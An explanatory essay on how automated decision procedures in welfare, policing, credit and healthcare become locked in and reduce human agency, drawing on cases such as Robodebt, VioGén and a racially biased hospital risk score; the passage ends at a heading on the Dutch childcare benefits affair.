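# Lock-in of automated decision procedures and the loss of human agency

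## Decision procedures and what automating them changes

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make or propose decisions about people that an official, a manager or a judge would otherwise make case by case. Governments use it to sort benefit claims, banks to grant credit, employers to shortlist applicants, and courts and police forces to estimate who will reoffend. The software ranges from a checklist on a web form to a language model, a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and can draft a legal ruling. Public debate about these systems usually concerns error and bias. But after years of relying on such software, an organisation may also be unable to work any other way, which economists call lock-in, and people inside and outside it may lose the ability to judge a case for themselves or to get a result changed.

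### The five parts of a decision procedure

A decision procedure is the settled way in which an organisation makes a certain kind of choice. An invented office that handles 10,000 benefit claims a year ("the benefits office" from here on) shows its five parts:

- **The question.** "Is this person eligible?" is one question and "how likely is this claim to be false?" is another. Staff can slide from the first to the second without noticing.
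- **The information admitted.** Payslips and a tenancy agreement count. What a caseworker noticed at the counter may not.
- **The options.** The office can pay, refuse, ask for more documents, or pay part of the sum while it makes inquiries.
- **The criterion.** This may be an income limit, or a threshold on a risk score.
- **Who may depart from the procedure or revise it.** A caseworker may be free to make an exception in one case; changing the rule for everybody takes a manager or a legislature.

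An office has a decision procedure whether or not anyone has written it down, and the procedure people follow may be cruder than the one they describe. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, reports that judges claim to consider many factors when they set bail. In one experiment, however, a rule with only two factors best fit the decisions of 75.5% of the participants. In trademark disputes, American federal judges work through tests of up to thirteen factors but appear to use only two. Comparisons between software and human judgment should be based on the procedures people actually follow.

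### From a written rule to an agent

The simplest software applies a written rule. British employers open their application forms with "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the legal right to work in the UK, and the form accepts only a yes or a no. *Key findings*, from an inquiry into recruitment by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, does not count the result as a decision, because the filter enforces a static rule and evaluates nothing about the candidate. Anyone can still read the question, the information and the criterion, but exceptions are no longer possible. An applicant whose permit arrives next week cannot explain this on the form, and there is no clerk who could allow for it.

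A statistical score changes the question being asked. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate whether a woman who has reported a violent partner will be harmed again. It calculates a risk level from the answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a weapon was used or whether the aggressor has shown controlling behaviour. According to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), women at the higher levels received police patrols past their homes and access to a shelter, and women with lower scores got less. The police still have to decide what protection a woman needs, but they now use a forecast to do it.

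A score also reflects less information than a judge's prediction. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's notation, software computes a prediction *f*(*X*) from recorded characteristics *X*, such as age and criminal history. A judge forms a prediction *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*), where *U* stands for relevant things missing from the record, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and *ε* for noise, such as the judge's fatigue. Replacing the judge with software removes the noise but also the relevant information in *U*.

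Automating a decision turns its criterion into a number. The program's score is a probability, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which it triggers an action. Suppose a benefits office thinks refusing an eligible person is four times as bad as paying an ineligible one. If *p* is the probability that a claimant is ineligible, refusing has an expected harm of 4(1 − *p*) and paying has an expected harm of *p*, so refusing does less expected harm only when *p* exceeds 0.8. An office that weighed the two errors equally would refuse above 0.5. Data can't settle which weighting is right, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the threshold a normative matter. In a program, though, it looks like a technical setting, and a supplier may have chosen it. None of this requires advanced technology. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which many American courts use before trial, combines nine factors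 whose weights appear to come from ordinary regression, rounded to whole numbers.

When a language model drafts the decision, the input, the criterion and the employee's job all change again. The Nevada Independent reported in *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* that Nevada's employment agency is rolling out a Google-run tool for appeals over unemployment benefits. The agency plans to send the transcript of a hearing to the model, which produces a ruling for a state employee to check. A transcript can include far more information than a form with fixed fields. The criterion is harder to find, however. State law still supplies it, but no single weight or threshold in the model corresponds to it, and an employee who doubts a draft has little to examine beyond the transcript and the draft's own reasons. The employee also checks reasons instead of writing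 them, and something may be lost in that change. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), which looks at child welfare, finds that language models on their own do not reproduce the way caseworkers reach a judgment. When a case is ambiguous, caseworkers meet with colleagues and supervisors to go over the family's whole situation.

Finally, an agent is software that carries out a series of steps by itself. At the benefits office, it might request a missing payslip, check an employer's records, enter the refusal and stop the payment. A person can intervene before a score or a draft ruling takes effect, but can intervene between an agent's steps only if somebody has built in a stop. The available options become the actions the agent has permission to take, so the engineer who sets those permissions acquires some of the authority that used to belong to the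 caseworker and her manager.

### Recommendation and decision

An automated recommendation is a score, ranking, flag or proposal that software produces for a person who formally decides. An automated decision takes effect without a person judging the case. Much law depends on this difference. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

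When the person who formally decides nearly always follows the software, the software is in effect making the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies lenders with consumers' credit scores. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman known in court papers as OQ asked SCHUFA what information it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score but kept its inputs and their weights secret, and said that its clients made the decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice rejected that defence. German judges had found that a poor score led a bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases, and the Court held that producing the score is itself a decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise OQ could not have got an explanation from anyone, because the agency would not have counted as making a decision and the lender generally does not know how the score was produced.

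Employers can also be wrong about whether their tools support human decisions or replace them. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* draws on talks with over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, and its main finding is that many of them are probably making solely automated decisions. Some had classed their tools as decision support. The employers volunteered and the ICO did not audit them, so the finding does not show how common the problem is across the economy.

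In 2024, US federal agencies had to flag AI systems that "control or significantly influence" outcomes touching rights or safety, but in 2025 they had to flag only those that serve as "the principal basis" for an outcome. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 systems across the two years and found 32 that had lost their flag, including software that triages threats at FBI field offices. In over half of these cases, the agency's reason was that the system did not form the principal basis of a decision. It is hard to prove whether a system does. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) notes that policies agree in rejecting a human rubber stamp but give no standard for recognising one.

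### Why organisations automate

Consistency may be the best of several good reasons to automate decisions. Two claimants in the same position should get the same answer, and human offices regularly fail to give it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of asylum cases in which outcomes varied extremely from judge to judge even though the cases were randomly assigned. They also describe work on bail by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in which judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk of misconduct at nearly the same rate as defendants with a 48% risk. A model that merely imitated the judges did better at reducing crime than the judges did, which suggests that much of the judges' error was noise.

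Faster decisions matter most to the people waiting for them. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) explains that the state had a backlog of appeals and few referees with the legal knowledge to hear them. For someone out of work, a delay of months is a harm in its own right. An official told The Nevada Independent that staff need three hours on average for a ruling that the software can produce in five minutes. His comparison leaves out the time for checking, but a careful half-hour check would still leave most of the saving intact. The rollout was held up because the software was less accurate than the agency wanted. In its own account of the project, on the website of the state technology officers' association NASCIO (2025), the state also promises more consistent application of the law and more time for referees to spend on interpretation.

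A high volume of cases makes human review expensive, which gives organizations a financial motive to automate. The ICO gives the example of a company with about 10,000 applications for 100 roles, which no recruiter could read carefully at a price the company would pay. Nevada's system costs $2.6 million in total, according to an Associated Press story in the Arab Times, *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026). The child welfare study warns that an agency that automates to save money may use the savings to justify further cuts.

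Accuracy depends on the tool. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated by simulation that their algorithm could bring up to 24.7% less crime, or up to 41.9% fewer people in jail. They took unusual care over the central difficulty that nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The results for the PSA are poorer. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that its recommendations produced more false alarms than judges working alone. In the first randomised field trial, with 1,891 cases, judges who saw the PSA followed it 70% of the time and made errors at about the same rate as judges who did not see it. An organisation that claims better accuracy has to show it for its own system, with its own staff using it.

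### What a 5% overturn rate means

Suppose the benefits office has bought a scoring system for all these reasons. The office handles 10,000 claims a year, and the software recommends refusing 800 of them. Caseworkers overturn 40 of those recommendations, and the office refuses the remaining 760 claims. Sixty people appeal, and 30 win.

The caseworkers' overturn rate of 40 out of 800, or 5%, could mean that the software is nearly always right or that nobody is checking it properly. In one scenario, 70 of the 800 recommendations are wrong. Caseworkers read every file and catch 40 of the errors, and the other 30 people all appeal and win. In another, 420 are wrong. Caseworkers skim the files, reverse the 40 most obvious errors, and refuse 380 people who were entitled to the money. Most of these people never appeal. The 60 people who do appeal are a representative sample of everyone refused,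 so half of them win. The office's annual figures are the same in both scenarios, with 40 reversals, 60 appeals and 30 successful appeals. To tell the scenarios apart, someone would have to reopen a random sample of the refusals.

VioGén has almost exactly this overturn rate. Spanish officers are trained to overrule it, yet they keep its score in about 95% of cases. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit by Eticas, concluded that the police were leaving the decision to an algorithm. The percentage alone is not enough to support that conclusion, and follow-up figures are more informative. According to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), about 8% of the women at "negligible" risk and 14% of those at "low" risk reported harm again, though one cannot say whether that is bad without knowing how officers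 would have done unaided.

It also helps to know which recommendations people reject. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who screen calls to a child maltreatment hotline. The screeners were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was a wrong estimate of the risk, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. Those staff were paying attention, but people in other settings show automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of weighing the evidence themselves. An overturn rate alone does not distinguish attentive review from automation bias.

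### How far such systems have spread

The fullest official count of government AI use is the US federal inventory, which lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies for 2025, up 105% from 1,757 the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings counts 41 agencies and a rise of 69%, from a higher 2024 total, and warns that agencies report on themselves and that clearer reporting rules explain some of the growth. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that about half of the entries, 1,818, had reached a pilot or full deployment. Many entries concern back-office work. Agencies flagged 445 as high-impact. At the Social Security Administration, 17 entries, just over half of its list, support public services and benefits processing.

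The number of entries in the inventory does not show how many people each system affects. VioGén would be one entry, yet it covered more than 100,000 active cases in November 2024. Over 85% of the high-impact systems in deployment also lack some of the required information on how the agency limits their risks, which is where a claimant would most want detail. Contractors helped develop 72% of the fully deployed systems for which agencies report who the developer was, and this bears on the fifth part of the procedure, the power to revise it.

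The benefits office could presumably drop its software in the first month. After ten years it might not be able to, because it would have fewer caseworkers, its records would be organized around the score, and only the supplier would understand the threshold. At what point does such a procedure become hard to change, even for people who agree that it should change? And what can the claimant, the caseworker and the legislature no longer do after that point?

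## What lock-in of a decision procedure means

Economists worked out how procedures become hard to change by studying railways, typewriters and car engines, and two of their terms also apply to the benefits office. Path dependence means that a later outcome depends on earlier events that need not have happened. Lock-in is a state in which a procedure persists, whether or not it is still the best one, because changing it is impossible or would take more money or effort than the people in charge can or will spend. Path dependence can occur without lock-in, since some outcomes that began by accident are easy to reverse.

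### How early events fix later ones

The rails are 4 feet 8.5 inches apart on over half of the world's railway routes. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, traces this gauge to the engineer George Stephenson, who knew it from a coal tramway near Newcastle and used it again for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, opened in 1830. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. None of the original equipment is still running, but the gauge has persisted because a railway almost never replaces all its track and rolling stock at once, so each replacement has to fit the equipment already in use.

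The economic historian Paul David wanted a stricter definition of path dependence than "history matters". In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, David (2000) calls a random process path dependent if its long-run probabilities evolve as a consequence of its own history. Tossing a fair coin is not path dependent, because after a million tosses the first ten have no visible effect on the share of heads. An example of a path-dependent process starts with an urn holding one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The share of red balls settles at a value that depends heavily on the first few draws. David also insists that path dependence does not by itself imply a bad result.

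*Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (David, 1994) explains why organisations are especially prone to lock-in. People coordinate by expecting one another to do what they did last time. The codes and channels through which staff exchange information resemble long-lived machinery. An organisation's rules must also be consistent with each other, which limits how far anyone can change one alone. At the benefits office, caseworkers might by now describe a claimant as "a 0.7", and the training manual, appeal letters and staffing plan might all use the same scale.

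### Arthur's condition

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) gave the standard model of how a technology's lead becomes permanent. Suppose local councils choose, one after another, between two systems for assessing claims, A and B. Each council that adopts a system makes it more useful to the next one, because the supplier fixes more faults and trained staff become easier to hire. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption.

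The payoffs appear in an early version of the model, Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. Take a council that prefers B. Let *a* be what A would be worth to it if nobody else used either system, and *b* what B would be worth, with *b* larger than *a*. Each earlier adopter of a system adds *s* to its value. If *m* councils already use A and *n* use B, then A is worth *a* + *sm* and B is worth *b* + *sn*. The council picks A, against its own preference, when

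*a* + *sm* > *b* + *sn*, which rearranges to *m* − *n* > (*b* − *a*)/*s*.

If the preference for B is worth 10 and each earlier adopter adds 2, a council that prefers B will still take A once A leads by more than 5 adopters. Suppose 20 councils use A, 14 use B, and *a* is zero. A is then worth 40 and B is worth 10 + 28 = 38, so the council takes A. Councils that prefer A take it too, so the lead can only grow. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a worked analysis of the mathematics, treats this lead as a point of no return.

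If half the councils prefer one system by 10 points, the other half prefer the other system by the same margin, and the councils choose in random order, the lead moves up or down by one with each adoption until one system is six ahead and wins. Each system has an even chance of winning, so knowing every council's preferences would not help anyone predict the winner. By the standard formula for a random walk, the contest lasts 36 adoptions on average (6 × 6).

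The model also gives a reason to act early. At a lead of 6, A is worth only 2 more than B to a council that prefers B, so any subsidy above 2 would make the council choose B. At a lead of 50, the subsidy would have to exceed 90. This is why Arthur concludes that small taxes and subsidies lose their effect after lock-in.

His strict assumptions are that each adopter chooses once, considering only present payoffs, and that nobody owns or promotes either system. If the gains from extra users level off, both systems can survive. The model describes separate adopters choosing in turn, so the inequality applies to a single benefits office only by analogy. In that analogy, the staff, forms and past cases already organised around the old procedure take the place of earlier adopters.

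### Is lock-in often harmful?

Arthur also described a case in which everyone ends up with the worse system. System A is worth 10 to its first user and B only 4, but B improves more with each adoption. After 30 adoptions each would be worth 13, and after 90 B would be worth 31 and A 19. Each newcomer compares only the systems' current values, so all of them choose A, and B never gets the users it needs to improve.

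Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, doubt that this happens much outside theoretical models. They argue that if people can see that B will be better, its owner can sell it below cost to the first users and recover the money later. If nobody can see it, the choice of A was unlucky, but no feasible arrangement would have avoided it. On their view, a market has failed only if somebody knew of an improvement worth its cost and people still didn't adopt it. That requires adopters who know almost nothing beyond their own next payoff, and someone better informed who passes up the profit from organising them.

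The famous examples of lock-in are also weaker than they first seemed. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the claim that the QWERTY keyboard is far slower than August Dvorak's 1930s layout rested on dubious experiments. Puffert reports ergonomic studies that give Dvorak an advantage of 2 to 6% at most, and an estimate of about 10% by the ergonomist Donald Norman. With gains that small, retraining typists may never pay for itself. The Betamax video format was not clearly better than VHS either, and its early cassettes were too short to record a football game.

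David (1999) answers in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* that the argument tends to be circular, because it takes the absence of a correction as evidence that there was nothing worth correcting. He also asks why the burden of proof should fall only on those who suspect a loss. Puffert adds that people choosing a new technique normally have poor foresight, so a loss that nobody could have foreseen may still be large and worth studying.

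Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) find no empirical support for harmful lock-in in private markets, but they write that less is known outside markets. For decision procedures, this is the more important limit on the sceptics' objection. Their argument relies on someone being able to profit by moving people to the better option. A lender with a bad credit model loses good customers to a rival, but a benefits office with a bad model keeps all its claimants because they have nowhere else to apply. The objection is therefore a good reason to demand evidence of harmful lock-in in each case, but a weaker reason to expect public agencies to correct themselves.

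### A test for lock-in

The dispute suggests a practical test, which is to ask whether the office would choose this procedure today if the new staff were already trained, the records were converted, and every other agency had adapted to a change. If it would, the procedure's merit is enough to explain why it is still there. If not, something else is keeping it in place, and switching cost is the first thing to look for.

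Track gauge shows how the test works. According to Puffert, many railway engineers would pick a broader gauge if the choice were open, but they don't think the gain is worth the cost of conversion. So the gauge is locked in, yet keeping it is still sensible, because whether to change depends on how the gain compares with the cost.

To answer, the office has to try the alternative, for example by running both procedures on the same random sample of closed files and having experienced people investigate the cases where the procedures disagree. Pointing out that the current procedure has lasted ten years would repeat the circular argument David complains of. The office also has to say what counts as better before the trial starts, because a manager who cares about the cost per claim and a claimant who cares about wrongful refusals could draw different conclusions from the same results.

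A procedure that passes may still be hard to leave. That difficulty doesn't matter until a better one is available, and by then leaving may be even harder.

### What makes leaving expensive

Suppose the benefits office runs this trial and finds a procedure that would save 2 million a year. Adopting it would cost 9 million.

The largest cost is the 4 million needed to hire and train staff, because the new procedure requires people who can assess a claim from the documents, and the office has let most of its experienced caseworkers go over ten years. Converting the records costs another 2 million, because the office has kept the fields the score requires and thrown away the caseworkers' notes. The files also contain little information about what happened to the people the office refused, which makes any rival procedure harder to test.

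The supplier's contract has three years left, and leaving early costs 1 million. Dependence on suppliers seems to be common. *Dismantling Digital Cages* (Nouws, Janssen and Dobbe, 2022) followed eleven Dutch public bodies that were writing rules for their own use of algorithms. It reports that most public organisations lack the capacity to build such systems and usually leave the work to outside companies, though the evidence is thin, since it comes from ten observed meetings and four interviews. An office that relies on an outside company may have to ask it what the current system does before specifying a new one.

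The last 2 million pays for changes at other agencies. The housing department and the tax office use the benefits office's score as an input, and their software will stop working without it. Real systems can have far more dependants. Pääkkönen's *Bureaucratic routines and error management in algorithmic systems* describes a Los Angeles programme that scores homeless people for housing and shares the data it collects with 168 organisations. Errors spread through the same connections. Nouws and colleagues retell the case of a Dutch woman whose wrongly registered car led to tax debts at several public bodies. She could not find out which of them could correct the record.

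The change saves 8 million over a four-year budget, less than the 9 million it costs, so the finance department rejects it. Over ten years it saves 20 million, a surplus of 11 million. Discounting future savings at 5% a year reduces the surplus to about 6.4 million, and the change still covers its cost at any discount rate up to about 18%. The office keeps the worse procedure because its budget covers only four years. Liebowitz and Margolis would ask why nobody lends the office the money, which would be a fair question for a private firm, but a public office may have no power to borrow.

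The party that pays for a change may also not be the one that receives the savings. Until the middle of the twentieth century, British railways hauled coal in small, outdated wagons that mostly belonged to collieries. Puffert reports estimates by the historian Peter Scott that modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24% a year. But the railways' own return was too low, because they had to compensate the wagon owners and would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. The wagons were replaced after the state had nationalised both the railways and the coal industry. Similarly, if half of the benefits office's 2 million in annual savings came from fewer hearings at an appeals tribunal with its own budget, the office would save only 1 million a year, and even the ten-year case would barely break even.

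Liability for past decisions is an unusual switching cost, because the office owes the money whether or not it changes its procedure. But a new procedure would lead people to ask what was wrong with the old one, so a manager may treat the whole liability as a cost of changing. In the worse scenario in the previous section, the office wrongly refused 380 people a year. If each of them lost 3,000, ten years of refusals come to 11.4 million, more than all the other costs together. Unlike the cost of a contract, this sum grows every year the office waits.

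### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what officials may do when faced with such a liability. From 2015 to 2019, the government used the scheme to pursue welfare recipients for debts that in many cases did not exist. The main account is the 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland.

Recipients had to declare their income every fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits under the name Centrelink, compared these declarations with the annual earnings employers had reported to the tax office. When the two did not match, it asked the recipient to explain the difference, sometimes for a job held years earlier. If the person did not reply, or could no longer find the payslips, the software spread the tax office figure evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

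Someone might earn 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half, truthfully declaring no income. The annual total is 26,000 dollars, which averages 1,000 a fortnight. The average makes it look as if the person hid 1,000 dollars in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 200 (an invented rate), the department would demand 400 dollars for each of those fortnights, or 5,200 in all, although the person owed nothing.

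The method was unlawful as well as inaccurate. The legislation tied the benefit to income in each fortnight, and an annual average does not show what anyone earned in a given fortnight. The government was responsible for establishing that a debt existed, but the scheme left recipients to disprove it.

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, had warned about averaging in late 2014, before the scheme began. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and said no new legislation was necessary. Officials had reviewed about 20,000 cases a year before the process went online in 2016, after which the department sent about 20,000 letters a week.

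In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Other members ruled the same way. The department accepted each loss and did not appeal. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, and they did not bind later cases. An appeal could have produced a public ruling on the whole scheme. The Commission also found that officials misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that the method was unlawful, and the department never had the advice finalised.

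Litigation ended the scheme. Two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, sued in the Federal Court in 2019, and in September the Solicitor-General advised that averaging had no proper legal basis. The government stopped raising debts on averages alone in November. Later that month it conceded Amato's case, and the court declared her debt invalid. *Curbing Algorithmic Kafka* (Nouws, 2026) attributes the end of the scheme to a court ruling after years of criticism, though the government had stopped averaging a few days before the court's order.

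When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, the judge said the government had unlawfully raised debts of at least A$1.76 billion against about 433,000 people, and that about 381,000 of them had paid a total of about A$751 million. The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. The Commission heard from mothers whose sons had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices. It called the scheme "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal".

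Lock-in through switching costs cannot explain why the scheme started, because in early 2015 there was nothing to switch from. Cabinet approved it without hearing about the legal problem, and the concealment is enough to explain its approval. Switching costs became relevant later, because the government had counted the expected savings in its budgets and lacked the staff to check hundreds of thousands of cases against real payslips. Most importantly, admitting the defect meant repaying everyone, and the amount owed grew with each month of collection.

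But the government did stop using the method about two months after the Solicitor-General's advice, without building a replacement first. The practical difficulties of stopping were evidently manageable once ministers could no longer doubt that the method was unlawful. The better explanation for its survival from 2017 to 2019 is that officials kept the defect from people with the authority to act on it, and they had a motive to do so because the liability was growing. So Robodebt fails the test, since no government that knew the law could have chosen it openly, but the difficulty of switching doesn't fully explain why it lasted. An inquiry into a bad procedure has to find out what the decision-makers had been told as well as how hard it would have been for them to change it.

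### Is software easier to correct than habit?

Some economists think worries about lock-in get the problem the wrong way round, because people are harder to change than software. Sendhil Mullainathan made this argument in The New York Times in 2019, citing a study he co-wrote on software that American hospitals used to find patients in need of extra care. The software predicted patients' medical costs as a proxy for how ill they would be. Black patients had received less care for the same illnesses and so had cost less, which led the software to underestimate their needs. The remedy, as Pääkkönen notes, was to retrain the software after the researchers had found the bias, but nobody has a comparable way to retrain thousands of doctors.

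One advantage of software is that a correction reaches every later case at once. Investigators can also rerun a program on old cases to see what it would have done, which they can't do with a caseworker. Human offices can also be very rigid. Pääkkönen cites a long line of research on bureaucracies whose routines became so strict that staff could no longer recognise when a procedure was not working.

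He also points to research on how work routines adapt as people carry them out. A caseworker can adjust the routine as soon as an unusual case comes up, whereas a program applies its fixed criteria until someone discovers an error and changes them. The hospital software was already in wide use when outside researchers found the problem, and they could find it only because they had access to the data.

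Correcting the program may also leave most of the procedure as it was. In the Los Angeles housing programme, an example Pääkkönen takes from the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, the same person could score high at one agency and low at another, because applicants told more to interviewers they trusted. In some parts of the city, a high score more or less meant getting an apartment. In others, staff took it as a sign that the applicant could not live independently, and refused them housing. Better weights in the formula would not have changed what applicants told interviewers or how staff interpreted the scores.

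Mullainathan's claim holds best when the fault is in the program and the organisation can detect it and has the right to change the code. The benefits office could raise its refusal threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 in an afternoon, if its contract allowed, but it would still need the 9 million to stop using a risk score to decide claims altogether.

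## How an automated recommendation frames a choice

Before a benefits office uses software to score how likely a claim is to be false, somebody has chosen what to predict, which records count as evidence and what a high score leads to. These choices frame the decision by fixing its question, categories, options and measure of success. Caseworkers then decide individual claims within that frame, usually without having helped design it.

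### From a goal to a score

Framing a choice for software takes roughly six steps: selecting a target, finding a proxy for it, defining categories, setting a threshold, ordering the cases, and leaving out whatever nobody recorded. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe a team working through most of these steps. One of the two researchers spent six months of 2017 as a data scientist at an American company they call DataVector. Its subsidiary CarCorp collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, and sold these "leads" to car dealers. Managers wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying.

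The team first needed a target, because a program cannot predict "quality". Some staff thought a good lead was someone with a high salary, while others thought it was someone who wanted a car the dealer had in stock. They settled on someone that particular dealer could finance.

A badly chosen target can do harm even when the predictions are accurate. Passi and Barocas give the example of American universities that predict how applicants will respond to a discount. A university can spend $20,000 on one poor student, or offer $5,000 each to four richer students who would otherwise go elsewhere. The four students' remaining tuition brings in an extra $240,000 over four years. Better predictions would only make the university better at moving aid away from people who need it.

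CarCorp's analysts then needed a proxy, a measurable quantity to use in place of the target. Dealers' past decisions were the obvious candidate, but few dealers shared them. The analysts knew that a credit score above 500 greatly improved a person's chance of approval, so they used that instead. In what Passi and Barocas call a chain of proxies, the credit score stood in for the dealer's decision, which stood in for the ability to get a loan, which stood in for quality.

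CarCorp had credit scores for only about 10% of its leads, and these came as ranges that varied by supplier. Using two categories, above and below 500, saved the team most of the work of reconciling the ranges. But a range such as 476–525 included people on both sides of the line, and the model classified them little better than chance. Designers also have to choose whom to make predictions about. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of a school system that wants to predict which pupils will fail to graduate and can score them in the 7th, 9th or 11th grade. If it waits until the 11th, it will have no score for anyone who has already left.

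The threshold of 500 would have changed whom the dealers heard about. The original plan was to match each person with the dealer most likely to lend, so almost everyone would have had some chance. The new plan would have kept people with credit scores below 500 from ever reaching a dealer, even if dealers had lent to people like them before. Passi and Barocas do not think the original plan was clearly fairer, because it would have repeated any prejudice in the dealers' past lending, whereas dealers using the credit score might have found customers they used to ignore. The team did not debate either point. Its decision depended much more on the available data, the cost of buying more and the need for a workable task.

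The order of cases matters whenever an organisation cannot deal with all of them. Suppose the benefits office can investigate 200 of its 10,000 claims and starts with the highest scores. It investigates the 200th claimant and not the 201st, although their scores may be almost identical. If two investigators leave, the cutoff score rises even though nobody decided to raise it.

Finally, the frame leaves out information that nobody recorded. CarCorp had little data on whom dealers approved and even less on why. One of its analysts said there are thousands of reasons for bad credit, such as a divorce or a gambling problem, and the company could not capture them. Testing the model may not reveal such gaps. If police arrest members of one group more often for the same conduct, a program trained on arrests will overestimate that group's crime. A test against other arrest records will still show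 good results, because the test data contain the same error.

CarCorp abandoned the project when the model failed, so the software never affected anyone's loan. Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in the company's other projects, but all their evidence comes from one firm.

### Options that never reach the agenda

Political scientists argued about framing long before this software existed. In the 1950s and early 1960s, Robert Dahl and other researchers studied power in American cities by looking at who won when people openly disagreed. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that people also exercise power when they keep an issue from coming up. Their example was a professor who resolves to challenge a policy at a faculty meeting and then says nothing, perhaps for fear of seeming disloyal. Researchers have no vote to count, but the people who benefit from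 the policy have still won. In Bachrach and Baratz's account, a group can exercise this kind of power even unconsciously, by keeping up customs and procedures that limit discussion to safe subjects.

This describes CarCorp's second plan well. A dealer would have chosen freely among the people the company sent him, and a study of his choices would not have shown the people below 500. They could have been excluded without anyone at CarCorp intending it. The options on a caseworker's screen can limit choices in the same way. If the benefits office's software offers only "pay", "refuse" and "investigate", a caseworker who thinks a claimant misunderstood the form has no option for helping the claimant correct it.

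Critics of Bachrach and Baratz asked how anyone could observe a decision that nobody had made. Software makes this easier in one respect, because an investigator with access to the code can find a threshold and list the people it excluded. It is much harder to notice information the designers never collected or an option they never considered.

### The use of cost in place of need

The hospital software from the previous section shows how much a proxy can matter. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the software's predictions and the underlying data, which outside researchers can rarely get for a commercial product. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

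The hospital ran a programme that gave people with complex illnesses extra care, including attention from dedicated nurses. The software calculated each patient's risk score from the previous year's insurance claims. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. For those above the 55th, it asked their own doctors to consider the programme.

This procedure also relied on a chain of proxies. The hospital wanted to enrol the patients who would benefit most. Health systems assume these are the patients with the greatest needs, but the software predicted costs instead. Black patients had to be considerably sicker than White patients to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

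The software predicted costs fairly well, and *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that it did so equally well for Black and White patients. But the same illness led to less spending on Black patients. Across the whole sample, Black patients averaged 1.90 active illnesses and $8,442 in yearly costs, while White patients averaged 1.20 and $7,540. That is about $4,440 per illness for Black patients and $6,280 for White patients, although the comparison is crude because some illnesses cost far more than others. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity test as a reliable measure.

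To estimate the effect on enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally sick at the threshold. The Black share of patients automatically identified for the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure depends on using the number of chronic illnesses to measure need.

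The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on more than 3.5 million patients and confirmed the bias, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. Working with the researchers, it built a version that predicted a combination of cost and health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. New York's regulators told the owner, UnitedHealth, to show that the software, Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or to stop using it, in a letter quoted in Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) reported that UnitedHealth defended the product.

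These data are more than ten years old and cannot show how current products behave. The repair also left in place the first assumption, that the sickest patients would benefit most.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

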